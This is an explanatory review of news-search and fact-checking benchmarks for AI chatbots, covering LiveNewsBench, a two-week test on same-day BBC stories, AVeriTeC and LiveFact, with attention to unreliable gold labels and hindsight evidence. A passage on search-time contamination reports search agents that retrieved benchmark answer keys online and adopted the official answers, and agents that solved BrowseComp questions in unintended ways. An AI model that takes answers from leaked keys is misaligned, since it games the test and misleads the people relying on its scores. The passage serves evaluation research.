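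A builder can look for such disagreements before releasing a test. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had six models answer each machine-written question three times, and dropped the question if more than 80% of the 18 answers agreed with one another but not with the label. This was meant to catch questions with more than one right answer, but it should also catch many false labels. To keep out rumours, another model searched the web for confirmation of each recent fact. People then checked 400 of the finished questions and found that the supporting facts were entirely correct for 94.2% of them, while 87.8% passed every check. Unlike *LiveNewsBench*, these methods use evidence from beyond the original articles, but they still cannot catch an error that the whole web repeats.

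### Leaving out answers that may change

*LiveNewsBench* instructs GPT-5.1 to avoid facts that are likely to change, such as the number of victims in an event. It also forbids questions with several possible answers and questions about what different reports said. Zhang and colleagues made these rules so that a single gold label would stay valid.

The rules probably make the labels more reliable, but they also remove the facts on which reporting is least stable, which are often the ones readers most want to know. They would exclude the death toll of the warehouse fire, for example, but could allow a question about the year the warehouse opened. The score therefore measures how well a model finds settled facts about recent events.

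To estimate accuracy on news in general, one would need

*A* = *s* · *A*ₛ + (1 − *s*) · *A*ᵤ

where *s* is the share of settled facts among the things people ask about, and *A*ₛ and *A*ᵤ are the model's accuracy on settled and unsettled facts. *LiveNewsBench* measures only *A*ₛ. If a model had 90% accuracy on settled facts and 60% on unsettled ones, and 30% of people's questions were about unsettled facts, its overall accuracy would be 81%. These numbers are invented, and the real *A*ᵤ could be much lower or nearly as high.

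Braintrust's results by subject weakly suggest that unsettled facts are harder. With You.com search, the four models averaged 88.1% on sports and 74.6% on disasters and accidents, the lowest of ten categories. Braintrust attributes this to disaster questions often asking for casualty figures and damage estimates that changed as the story developed. If that is right, the rules failed to exclude some of these questions. But the models' accuracy on disasters rose to 80.2% when they received more search results, so part of the gap came from searches that missed the answer.

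The rules also work better against updates than against corrections. GPT-5.1 can predict that a death toll may rise, because death tolls usually do, but nothing in an article marks a mistaken name or date as doubtful. Some errors therefore stay in the question set.

Other builders make similar exclusions. *LiveBrowseComp*, for example, leaves out running box-office totals and league standings. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial search, shows that builders can keep questions whose answers change if a reliable database exists. It stores each question as a small program that recomputes the gold label from professional financial data. Over three days, the correct answer changed for 70% of the questions. No such database exists for most news, so builders who want to keep unsettled facts have to date their labels, as in *LiveFact*. Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension with answers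 that change as events unfold.

### Finding the answer key online

A model that can search the web for news can also find copies of the test it is taking. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to measure how often this happens. The researchers ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on well-known question sets and checked whether the agents retrieved pages from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test for about 3.4% of the questions. In some cases an agent noted that it had found the official answer and dropped its own. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions across their tests fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, the effect on the score for the whole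 exam is about half a point at most.

Leaks are more common on older tests that many websites have copied. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues tracked an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch through six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which consists of questions from medical entrance exams, it found pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the items. Its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it opened such a page and 79% of the time just afterwards. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set. Its score was 97% without search and only slightly higher, 99%, with it, because a leak can inflate a score only on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

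The correction to a score can be small when developers look for leaks themselves. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

None of these measurements used news questions, but *LiveNewsBench* is exposed to the same problem because its questions and answers are public, and each release can keep spreading until the next one replaces it. Builders can reduce the risk by filtering. *Glasseek* (2026) removed the names of benchmarks and known sources of leaks from both the agent's queries and its search results. This kind of filter suits a news test well because it doesn't remove newspaper articles.

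Restricting a search by date is riskier. Han and colleagues also limited their agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, which should exclude later copies of the answers. In a news test, the same limit would also exclude later reports. If the builder released the warehouse fire question on Tuesday, an agent could not find Wednesday's story about the coroner and would score best by repeating the wrong death toll. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends putting a date on both the task and its gold label when a test uses the live web. Those dates at least let a marker distinguish an agent that found the answer key from one that found newer reporting.

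## A two-week test of chatbots on same-day BBC stories

The articles behind a *LiveNewsBench* question can be published up to 11 days after the event, which gives reporters time to establish the facts. In *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues instead asked six commercial chatbots about BBC stories on the day the stories appeared. The test ran from 9 to 22 February 2026.

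### How the test worked

Every day, a program collected the top articles from six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from each service's articles, which made 150 a day and 2,100 in all. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a named source. One Hindi question asked when and where on a road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed. The wrong options were plausible, so a chatbot that found a different article on the same topic would often pick one of them.

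The researchers aimed to ask the questions at about 3 p.m. local time in each region, and began each one with the day's date. The chatbots searched the web with their own companies' tools, gave their reasons and sources, and chose an option. Only the chosen letter counted, so they could get the answer from any outlet. The six chatbots gave 12,600 answers in total. The models' knowledge cutoffs ran from October 2023 to January 2025, so none had seen the events in training.

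### Accuracy by model and language

| Model | All six services | Hindi | Range across the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.9–98.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 95.7–98.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 90.9–97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 82.0% | 90.6–95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 85.7–88.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 68.3–74.3% |
| Average | 88.1% | 79.3% | 88.9–91.3% |

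These scores are high for news a few hours old. GPT-3 with search results had correctly answered only about two thirds of the weekly quiz questions in *RealTime QA*. The test included GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, mainly for reference. The other five models averaged 91.9%.

Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the test, scored highest. The researchers took steps to limit the advantage this gave it and estimate that any remaining advantage is at most about one point. It led Grok 4 by only 0.6 points, or about 13 questions, so the two are effectively tied, and overturning a handful of labels could reverse their order.

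Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. They write Hindi fluently, and without web search they scored near 60% on the Hindi questions, about as high as on the English ones. But search helped them less in Hindi, adding 15 points to GPT-5's score, compared with 31 in English. This suggests that they have more trouble finding Hindi reporting than reading it. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article by two of the researchers, nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most across the study were primarily in English.

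Some of the gap comes from the test itself. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on those subjects in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, so a reader in Delhi might get better answers. The mix of subjects doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because Hindi still trailed on education stories alone.

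### Without the options, and without search

People who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually give it five answers to choose from. To measure how much the options helped, the researchers took 150 questions from a later day, 6 April 2026, and asked them with and without options. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro) graded the answers given without options. Over 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on the judge.

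| Model | Without options | With options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (100 questions) | 82–86% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.3–76.7% | 93.3% |
| Grok 4 | 78.7–79.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0–78.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7–66.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3–47.3% | 69.3% |

Suzgun and colleagues write that the models rank in the same order with or without answer options, but in their figures Claude Sonnet 4.5 is second with options and fourth without. The differences are small (0.6 points is one question in 150), so the safer conclusion is that the test separates the strong models from the weak ones in both formats. Gemini 3 Pro's results leave out Hindi and French, because some of its answers or the judges' verdicts were missing.

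Lucky guesses account for little of the loss. Suppose a chatbot knows the answer with probability *k* and otherwise picks one of the five options at random. Its expected score is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/5

A score of 86.9% implies that *k* is about 0.84, so guessing would add only about three points. The options must help in other ways. One question from February was about the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 did not find the BBC's figure, but it worked out a rate of about 6,050 per 100,000 people from other data and correctly chose the nearest option, 6,240. The options also rule out any figure that isn't listed, which may steer a chatbot away from a source that disagrees with the BBC. If so, source divergence is more common when people ask their own questions than it was in the two-week test.

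The researchers also tested four of the chatbots without web search on the 350 US & Canada questions from the two weeks. Their scores fell from 89–97% with search to 51–61% without it. Grok 4's score fell the most (46 percentage points) and GPT-5's the least (31).

A score above 50% without search is surprisingly high, given that no model answered more than 21.5% of the human-checked *LiveNewsBench* questions correctly without search. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, which explains part of the difference. Another reason is that a story published today can contain old facts. For example, one question about a murder-for-hire case asked which Indian government department housed the intelligence service where a suspect had allegedly worked. A model could have learned that from an encyclopedia years earlier. The top score of 95% therefore covers both new and old facts in the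 day's stories.

### Questions with a false premise

Because people often misremember the news, the researchers tested how chatbots handle questions with false premises. They had Gemini 3 Flash change one detail in each of 100 US & Canada questions, taken from four days, to make the premise false. They also added a sixth option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer". One altered question, about Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name, included the false claim that he had died at 84. It was his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name without mentioning that he was alive.

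| Model | Ordinary questions | False-premise questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Random guessing among six options would score 16.7%, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten points, so it is unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, but GPT-5 clearly came last.

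The last column shows how often the model pointed out or corrected the false detail in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 78% of the questions but chose the right option for only 46%, so someone who read its reasoning would have been warned of the error in many of the cases marked wrong. Grok 4 did the opposite, choosing the right option more often than it flagged the false detail. The researchers think that its searches often turned up the true facts even when it had not noticed the mistake. It may also have chosen "Insufficient information" because it found nothing to support the other options, and that answer would be marked correct even if the model didn't understand what was wrong.

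Some of the alterations were harsh. The Center for Progressive Reform had reported that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, but one altered question attributed this figure to the Heritage Foundation. A chatbot that answered 53% was marked wrong even though the number was correct. The results show that a false detail can easily mislead these systems, but they don't measure how often this happens to ordinary users, whose mistakes are not written to deceive.

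### Why answers counted as wrong

The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers in the two-week test. Three model judges sorted them into eight categories.

| Type of error | Number | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: found nothing useful | 581 | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Source divergence: used a source with different details | 490 | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Malformed answer | 137 | 9.2% | 1.1% |
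| Put its own reasoning above the evidence | 123 | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or body | 67 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Lost a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The shares are approximate. All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. For the remaining 9.4%, each judge chose a different category, so the final category came from a fixed order of priority. No person has checked a sample of the verdicts.

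The malformed answers are weak evidence of whether the models knew the news. On the question about the Indian intelligence service, GPT-5 entered A and then explained that the correct option was D.

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main weakness, since the two largest categories make up 71.5% of the errors. When a chatbot found the right source, it usually extracted the right answer. But the model itself makes some of the retrieval decisions, such as what to search for and which page to rely on. One question asked how much US tariffs had raised in the previous year. The BBC's figure was $240 billion. Gemini 3 Pro found figures of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion and chose the last, so a better search engine would not have helped much.

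The 490 cases of source divergence are 3.9% of the 12,600 answers. In some, the chatbot clearly made an error by answering the wrong question, such as giving a country's crude oil imports when the question asks for all its imports, or counting only the men in a cricket tournament. In others, two sources give different answers to the same question. The gold label is then the answer the BBC printed, and finding out which answer is true would take further investigation.

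The researchers did not separate these two kinds of case, so nobody knows how many of the 490 answers were false. If all of them were true, average accuracy would rise by 3.9 points, from 88.1% to 92.0%. The correction for this category is therefore between zero and 3.9 points.

It would matter most for Hindi. About 434 of the wrong answers were to Hindi questions, and the judges attributed 38.5% of those to source divergence. That is about 167 answers, or 8% of all Hindi answers, compared with about 3% for the other five services together. If all these answers counted as right, accuracy would be about 87% in Hindi and 93% elsewhere, and the gap would shrink from 10.6 points to 5.7. Nearly half of the Hindi gap therefore depends on whether the BBC's details were better than those in the sources the chatbots used.

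### How many merchant mariners are Indian?

The researchers illustrate the Hindi problem with a question from 9 February about what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The options were 5%, 7%, 10%, 12% and 15%. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, which was therefore counted as the correct answer. GPT-5 answered 10%, citing a maritime news site. Stanford HAI describes 10–12% as the figure that circulates globally and treats GPT-5's answer as a failure to find the Hindi article.

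The evidence favours the higher figures. The Directorate General of Shipping's *Maritime SheEO Conference* (2025), a presentation by India's shipping regulator, put the country's share at approximately 12%, with nearly 308,000 seafarers. It dates from 30 October 2025, more than three months before the question. BIMCO and ICS's *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), a count that two international shipping associations publish every five years, came later. It lists 140,718 Indian officers and 171,218 ratings (sailors below officer rank) in a world total of 2,565,580. The share is

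(140,718 + 171,218) / 2,565,580 ≈ 12.2%

By this count, the right answer was 12%, which was one of the options. The gold label and GPT-5's answer are therefore both wrong, and a chatbot that chose 12% would have been marked wrong.

The BBC may have relied on an older count. News On AIR's *India becomes world’s second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, gives the country's share as 5.2% in 2015 and 6% in 2021, so 7% would have been close a few years earlier. Definitions may also matter, because BIMCO and ICS count seafarers who hold internationally recognised certificates and are available for work, while the question asks about "working" mariners. The two organisations also collect national figures from maritime administrations, so their number for India may come from the same records as the regulator's and should not count as fully independent confirmation.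 India's total nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026, and part of that rise may come from better counting.

Even with these doubts, 7% is a poor standard for marking an answer about February 2026. The researchers call such errors "globally plausible but locally wrong", but here the English-language figure was closer to the best available count than the Hindi article's figure was. The case shows that chatbots rely on English sources for Hindi questions, but it is weak evidence that this misinforms Hindi speakers.

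Other sample errors also involve conflicting figures. The BBC reported that 125 million people had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, a number that several outlets had printed. Its answer also mentioned figures from the ratings company Nielsen of 124.9 million viewers for the game and 128.2 million for the show. If those figures are correct, the BBC had probably given the audience for the game. The gold label, 125 million, was still the option closest to Nielsen's figure for the show, so it was fair to mark the chatbot wrong, but in a test without options the answer key would have been inaccurate.

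One question was about floods in Morocco. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found articles that gave a figure of 50,000, which may well have been an earlier count from the same evacuation. Because 50,000 was not one of the answer options, the model chose 10,000, which matched neither source.

### Literal marking

The researchers checked the questions by hand and corrected four defective gold labels. Two questions had the same text under two different letters. In a third, Gemini 3 Flash's explanation did not match its own answer, and in a fourth, leftover text from the question-writing program appeared in place of the letter. With six chatbots, four questions can affect at most 24 of 12,600 answers, so the corrections hardly changed the average.

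They left other doubtful labels unchanged. One question asked for the length of the border between India and Bangladesh. The article gave it as "2,500 miles", or about 4,023 km, while the usual official figure is 4,096 km. The two figures are close but matched different answer options, so a chatbot that chose the more precise one was marked wrong.

Omitting qualifiers from the answer options caused similar problems. The BBC wrote that the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry* cost "less than C$5m" an episode, but the correct option was "C$5m". An episode that cost C$3m would fit the article but not the option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found several estimates, including the article's "less than" figure in two other places, and chose C$3.6m. That was wrong regardless of the missing qualifier, because the BBC had given $3.6m as the equivalent in US dollars. In another question, "more than 34%"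 in the article became "34%" in the options.

The researchers also describe some labels as rounded figures that a careful model might refine. Their example is the BBC's statement that the teen drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged "about six million viewers" over its run. Grok 4 calculated an overall average of 4.95 million from Wikipedia's average for each season and chose five million. Rounding can't explain the difference between 4.95 million and six million. Either Wikipedia's season figures are wrong or incomplete, or the BBC's number is too high and the label is false.

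Suzgun and colleagues have not counted these borderline questions, though they plan a closer audit. The questions probably have little effect on the average score, but they could matter a good deal for the best chatbots, which make few errors. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, answered about 92 of the 2,100 questions wrong. If 1% of the labels were false or arbitrary, those 21 questions could account for nearly a quarter of its errors.

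The judges in the test without options accepted paraphrases and close rounding, so "roughly $50,000" would pass if the correct answer was exactly $50,000. A stricter, literal comparison would have made the loss of 16 to 17 points larger.

### One outlet, on one day

The BBC is an unusual source for a search test. It is prominent, and other outlets often cover the same stories, so the answers should be easy to find. Scores might be lower for a small local newspaper. But the BBC also tells AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay off its site, and it has threatened legal action against companies that take its content without permission.

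The chatbots' citations differ accordingly. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9% and Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1%. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini almost never did. A chatbot may score lower because its company respects the BBC's wishes, so the ranking partly reflects companies' legal policies.

These citations also provide a rough check on the gold labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 90.4% of the labels while citing other sources. Some matches were guesses, and some of the other outlets had probably copied the BBC or used the same news agency. Still, most of the BBC's details must have been available elsewhere in the same form. The check is weakest for details that only the BBC had reported, which are the kind the question writer was looking for.

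Some questions avoid the problem by naming their source. One Russian question was about which military specialisations were listed in a soldier's contract "according to the BBC article". GPT-5 answered from another outlet's account, which was wrong even if that account was true, because the question was about the article. The question about merchant mariners named no source, so it was about the facts themselves. The test marks both kinds of question the same way, so its score mixes faithfulness to the BBC with factual accuracy.

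Each question's label depends on a single article, though the opening words ("Today is February 9, 2026") might suggest that the label is the correct answer as of that date. India's shipping regulator had already published its figure of 12% by then, so the label of 7% looks wrong even for that date.

The researchers also left the gold labels as they were on the day of publication, except for four that they repaired. The appendix quotes the BBC's wording beside many of the sample errors, but it doesn't mention checking any label against a later version of the article or a later report. One question, from 16 February, asked how many of the nine people killed in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, were children. The BBC article said six, and GPT-5 answered five, citing *People* magazine. An official list of the victims could show which was right, but the researchers do not report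 consulting one.

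## Claims judged on early evidence and on later reports

In the BBC test, the gold labels did not change after the day of publication. Other researchers start from a claim that is already circulating and take the gold label from a verdict that fact-checkers published later. The model reads the claim, usually with some evidence, and has to reach the same verdict. These labels should be more reliable than those from same-day articles because they draw on later reporting. But whoever builds the test has to decide which evidence the model may see, and much of the evidence behind a verdict may not have existed when the claim appeared.

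### Early fact-check collections

Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, released 12,800 short statements that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking website, had rated on a six-point scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Wang's programs predicted each rating from the statement's wording and some metadata, which can only work if false statements tend to differ from true ones in those respects.

In *FakeNewsNet*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) collected whole articles. They took verdicts on political stories from PolitiFact and on celebrity stories from GossipCop, a website that scored stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). They counted every GossipCop story below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of the site's stories scored below 5, which left too few real ones, so they added articles from the entertainment site E! Online and counted all of them as real because the outlet was well known and trusted.

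*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) adds evidence to 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, an annotator broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages, and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Another annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the researchers dropped the claim if there was still disagreement. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look false, so 62% of the test claims are "refuted".

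### Evidence from after the claim

AVeriTeC's annotators searched for evidence with a search bar that showed only pages from before the claim. This limit was meant to fix a problem that Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) had described in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. One of their examples is a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Before the fact-check, no credible source had written that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to. PolitiFact refuted the claim by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines used squalene harvested from sharks, and its article then became the evidence against the claim.

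Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 75 false claims. In only 20 cases (27%) did the fact-checkers find evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 cases (65%), they had to know what the claim was based on, such as a satirical article or a misread law. A system that searches only for contradicting text would miss most of these claims.

A survey of fact-checking datasets proposed that the evidence in a test must be sufficient to justify the verdict and must contain nothing that became available only after the fact-check. None of the ten datasets of real misinformation in the survey met both requirements. In the largest, MultiFC, at least 69.7% of 16,244 false claims came with evidence that was taken from a fact-check or discussed the claim's truth. A classifier trained on this data had apparently learned to find the verdict in the evidence, since it correctly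 rated 59% of the PolitiFact claims that had such evidence but only 26% of those without it.

Later evidence can also reflect changes that occurred after a claim was made. Glockner and colleagues checked 100 other MultiFC claims by hand and found five that were false when made but had since become true. A model that relied on the newer evidence would be marked wrong for correctly judging these claims to be true now.

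Some test builders still use the fact-check itself as evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gives the model the fact-checker's article after GPT-4o-mini has removed every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. The remaining text contains the fact-checker's findings, so the test measures whether a model can draw the conclusion from finished research.

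Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much LLM fact-checkers benefit from later evidence. They begin with the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 and allowed them again on 27 May 2021, after the evidence had changed and the idea had begun to attract serious attention.

Researchers found reliable publication dates for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of AVeriTeC evidence, and 419 of those (18.8%) were published after the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who built AVeriTeC, had warned that their protection against later evidence was only "approximate", partly because Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. Annotators could also use documents linked from the fact-check without finding them through the date-limited search bar.

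In Lu and Setiawan's test, accuracy was 78.2% with only the evidence from before the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence. They attribute 3.1 points of the gain to hindsight. The rest came from having more evidence, because the date limit also removed many pages they could not date. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, the limit made almost no difference, as only 4.1% of the evidence was newer than the claim.

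Limiting evidence by date does not stop a model from using outcomes it learned in training. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the AVeriTeC claims without any evidence. It correctly labelled 42% of the true claims, but only 13% after they masked the names of people, places and organisations. They interpret this drop as a sign that the model had memorised outcomes. A control model that could not have learned the outcomes did not show the same drop. However, masking also makes some claims impossible to judge. In one case, the software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so the claim became that an unnamed country "has developed a new vaccine to fight" an unnamed person.

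*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a competition on claims that combine text and pictures, has the same weakness. The evidence must be older than the claim, but only 22 of the test claims are newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge cutoff of January 2025.

### How LiveFact works

*LiveFact* uses new events so that models can't rely on memory, and limits hindsight by giving them only the evidence published by a set date. Every night in November 2025, a program collected the leading stories from the "World" section of Google News. After removing duplicates, Xu and colleagues had 737 events. They searched for coverage of each event and sorted the 25,064 results by publication date.

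If *T* is the date of the headline, the evidence set *E*(−3) contains everything published up to three days before *T*, *E*(0) contains everything published up to and including *T*, and *E*(+3) contains everything published up to three days after *T*.

OpenAI's o4-mini read the headline and all the evidence, and wrote about six claims per event, divided almost equally into real, fake and ambiguous ones. An ambiguous claim starts from true facts and adds something that the evidence can neither confirm nor refute. These examples, slightly shortened, come from the January 2026 edition, which Xu and colleagues published on Hugging Face:

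| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Finnish police seized a ship sailing from Russia and arrested two people over suspected sabotage of an undersea cable. | real |
| Finnish police arrested seven Russians and confirmed that the ship was carrying explosives for underwater sabotage. | fake |
| The crew targeted the cable to disrupt Finland's emergency communications during a military exercise. | ambiguous |

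The researchers reviewed every claim themselves in at least three rounds, and more than 90% passed. Most of the rejected claims were ambiguous, such as the claim that UN Secretary-General António Guterres paused for exactly 12 seconds during the final session of the COP30 climate summit.

### Fixed and dated labels

The model receives a claim *c*, one of the evidence sets, and a short note *k* on the people and places involved. Its answer is

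*ŷ*(δ) = *f*(*c*, *E*(δ), *k*), where δ is −3, 0 or +3

and can be "Real", "Fake" or "Ambiguous". Xu and colleagues compare this answer with two gold labels. The fixed label, *y*ᶜᴸˢ, is the final verdict on the claim and is the same for every δ. The dated label, *y*ᴵᴺᶠ(δ), depends on whether a human expert could reach the correct verdict from *E*(δ). If so, it matches the fixed label, and if not, it is "Ambiguous".

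| Label | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| Dated, day of the headline | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Dated, three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |
| Fixed | 1,468 | 1,451 | 1,473 |

Each row adds up to 4,392 claims. The fixed labels mark 2,919 of them as real or fake. The evidence could settle 694 of these (24%) three days before the headline, 2,794 (96%) on the day, and 2,903 (99%) three days after. Nearly all the increase happens by the day of the headline.

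By this definition, early evidence can be incomplete, but it can never justify a verdict that later turns out to be wrong. In the invented warehouse fire, newspapers reported 12 deaths on Monday, and the coroner corrected the toll to 9 on Wednesday. The fixed label for "Twelve people died" would be "Fake". An expert could not have reached that verdict from Monday's evidence, so Monday's label would be "Ambiguous". A model that relied on Monday's newspapers and answered "Real" would be marked wrong, whereas *NewsBench* would accept that answer.

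### Always answering "Ambiguous"

Three days before the headline, the dated label is "Ambiguous" for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims. A program that gave this answer every time, without reading anything, would have an accuracy of

3,698 / 4,392 ≈ 84.2%

None of the 18 models in the main results did as well. The best, Qwen3-32B, reached 82.8%.

Xu and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. For each label, precision *P* is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the claims with that label that the model finds. The F1 score for the label is

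F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores. The program that always answers "Ambiguous" has a precision of 0.842 and a recall of 1 on that label, so its F1 there is 0.914. It scores 0 on "Real" and "Fake", which makes its macro-F1 0.914 / 3, or about 0.30.

### Which models noticed that evidence was missing

| Model | Accuracy, three days before | Macro-F1, three days before | Accuracy, three days after |
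|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Ambiguous" | 84.2% | 0.30 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 0.61 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 0.64 | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 78.7% | 0.60 | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 0.55 | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 0.54 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 66.7% | 0.54 | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.2% | 0.51 | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 37.8% | 0.38 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 23.7% | 0.34 | 69.4% |

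All these scores use the dated labels. GPT-5.2 had the best macro-F1 on the early evidence and stayed fairly accurate later. Llama 3.3 70B did worst of the models shown, giving definite verdicts on most claims that nobody could yet have settled. The three models with the highest accuracy after the event also gave definite verdicts too early fairly often.

Xu and colleagues measure awareness of missing evidence by subtracting a model's accuracy on the fixed labels from its accuracy on the dated labels, three days before the headline. Llama 3.1 8B, which they call "uncertainty aware", has the largest gap, at 38 points. But the program that always answers "Ambiguous" would have a gap of 51 points. Llama 3.1 8B has a higher macro-F1 than that program, so it must have recognised some of the claims that the early evidence could settle. It was still wrong about half the claims once the evidence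 was available, which suggests that its early score partly reflects a general preference for particular answers.

The overall ranking has a related flaw because it averages 12 scores, including those on the fixed labels three days before the headline. A model that followed the early evidence perfectly would match the fixed label only for the 694 claims already settled and the 1,473 that stayed ambiguous, or 49.3% of the total. GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.8% because it guessed correctly on some claims that the evidence left open. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that high scores here often reflect guessing, but still include them in the average.

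GPT-5.2's mistakes were mostly cautious. Of the 1,390 claims labelled "Fake" on the day of the headline, it called 83.2% fake and only three real. It answered "Ambiguous" for 147 and gave no answer for 83. Xu and colleagues attribute the missing answers to safety filters reacting to sensitive subjects.

Some of that caution looks justified. One claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded during White House talks that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered "Ambiguous" because the coverage did not confirm the demand. Xu and colleagues count this as an error and write that the evidence contradicts the claim. But they store only headlines as evidence, and it is hard to see how those could rule out a private demand.

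In the December 2025 edition, a month later, always answering "Ambiguous" on the early evidence would have been 83.7% accurate, again more than any of the eight models tested. DeepSeek V3.1 had 82.8% accuracy and Llama 3.3 70B had 22.6%.

### Invented claims, headlines and a short window

*LiveFact* uses fake claims generated by o4-mini, which was instructed to fabricate plausible-sounding details, rather than rumours that people spread. Some of these claims are easy to spot. For example, a model could use the date alone to reject a January 2026 claim that a leaked memo revealed Keir Starmer's plans to rejoin the EU single market "by 2025".

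The ambiguous claims also follow a pattern. The instructions suggest stating a public figure's private motive as fact. In the first five events of the January edition, all ten ambiguous claims are about someone's intentions, with phrases such as "specifically intended to" and "primarily motivated by". A model could learn to answer "Ambiguous" whenever a claim contains such a phrase. One could test how much the wording alone reveals the answer by running the models on the claims without evidence.

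For copyright reasons, Xu and colleagues store only the title, source and date of each article. A headline can confirm that Thailand released 18 Cambodian soldiers, but it seldom contains enough detail to refute an invented claim. The test therefore measures how well models judge claims from headlines. A chatbot that can open the articles might do better, or it might find more conflicting details.

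"Three days before" can also fall after the event. The Finnish case has the date 4 January 2026 in its identification number, but its evidence includes a 31 December Reuters headline about the ship's seizure. If the case's own headline is also dated 4 January, the earliest evidence set already contained news of the seizure.

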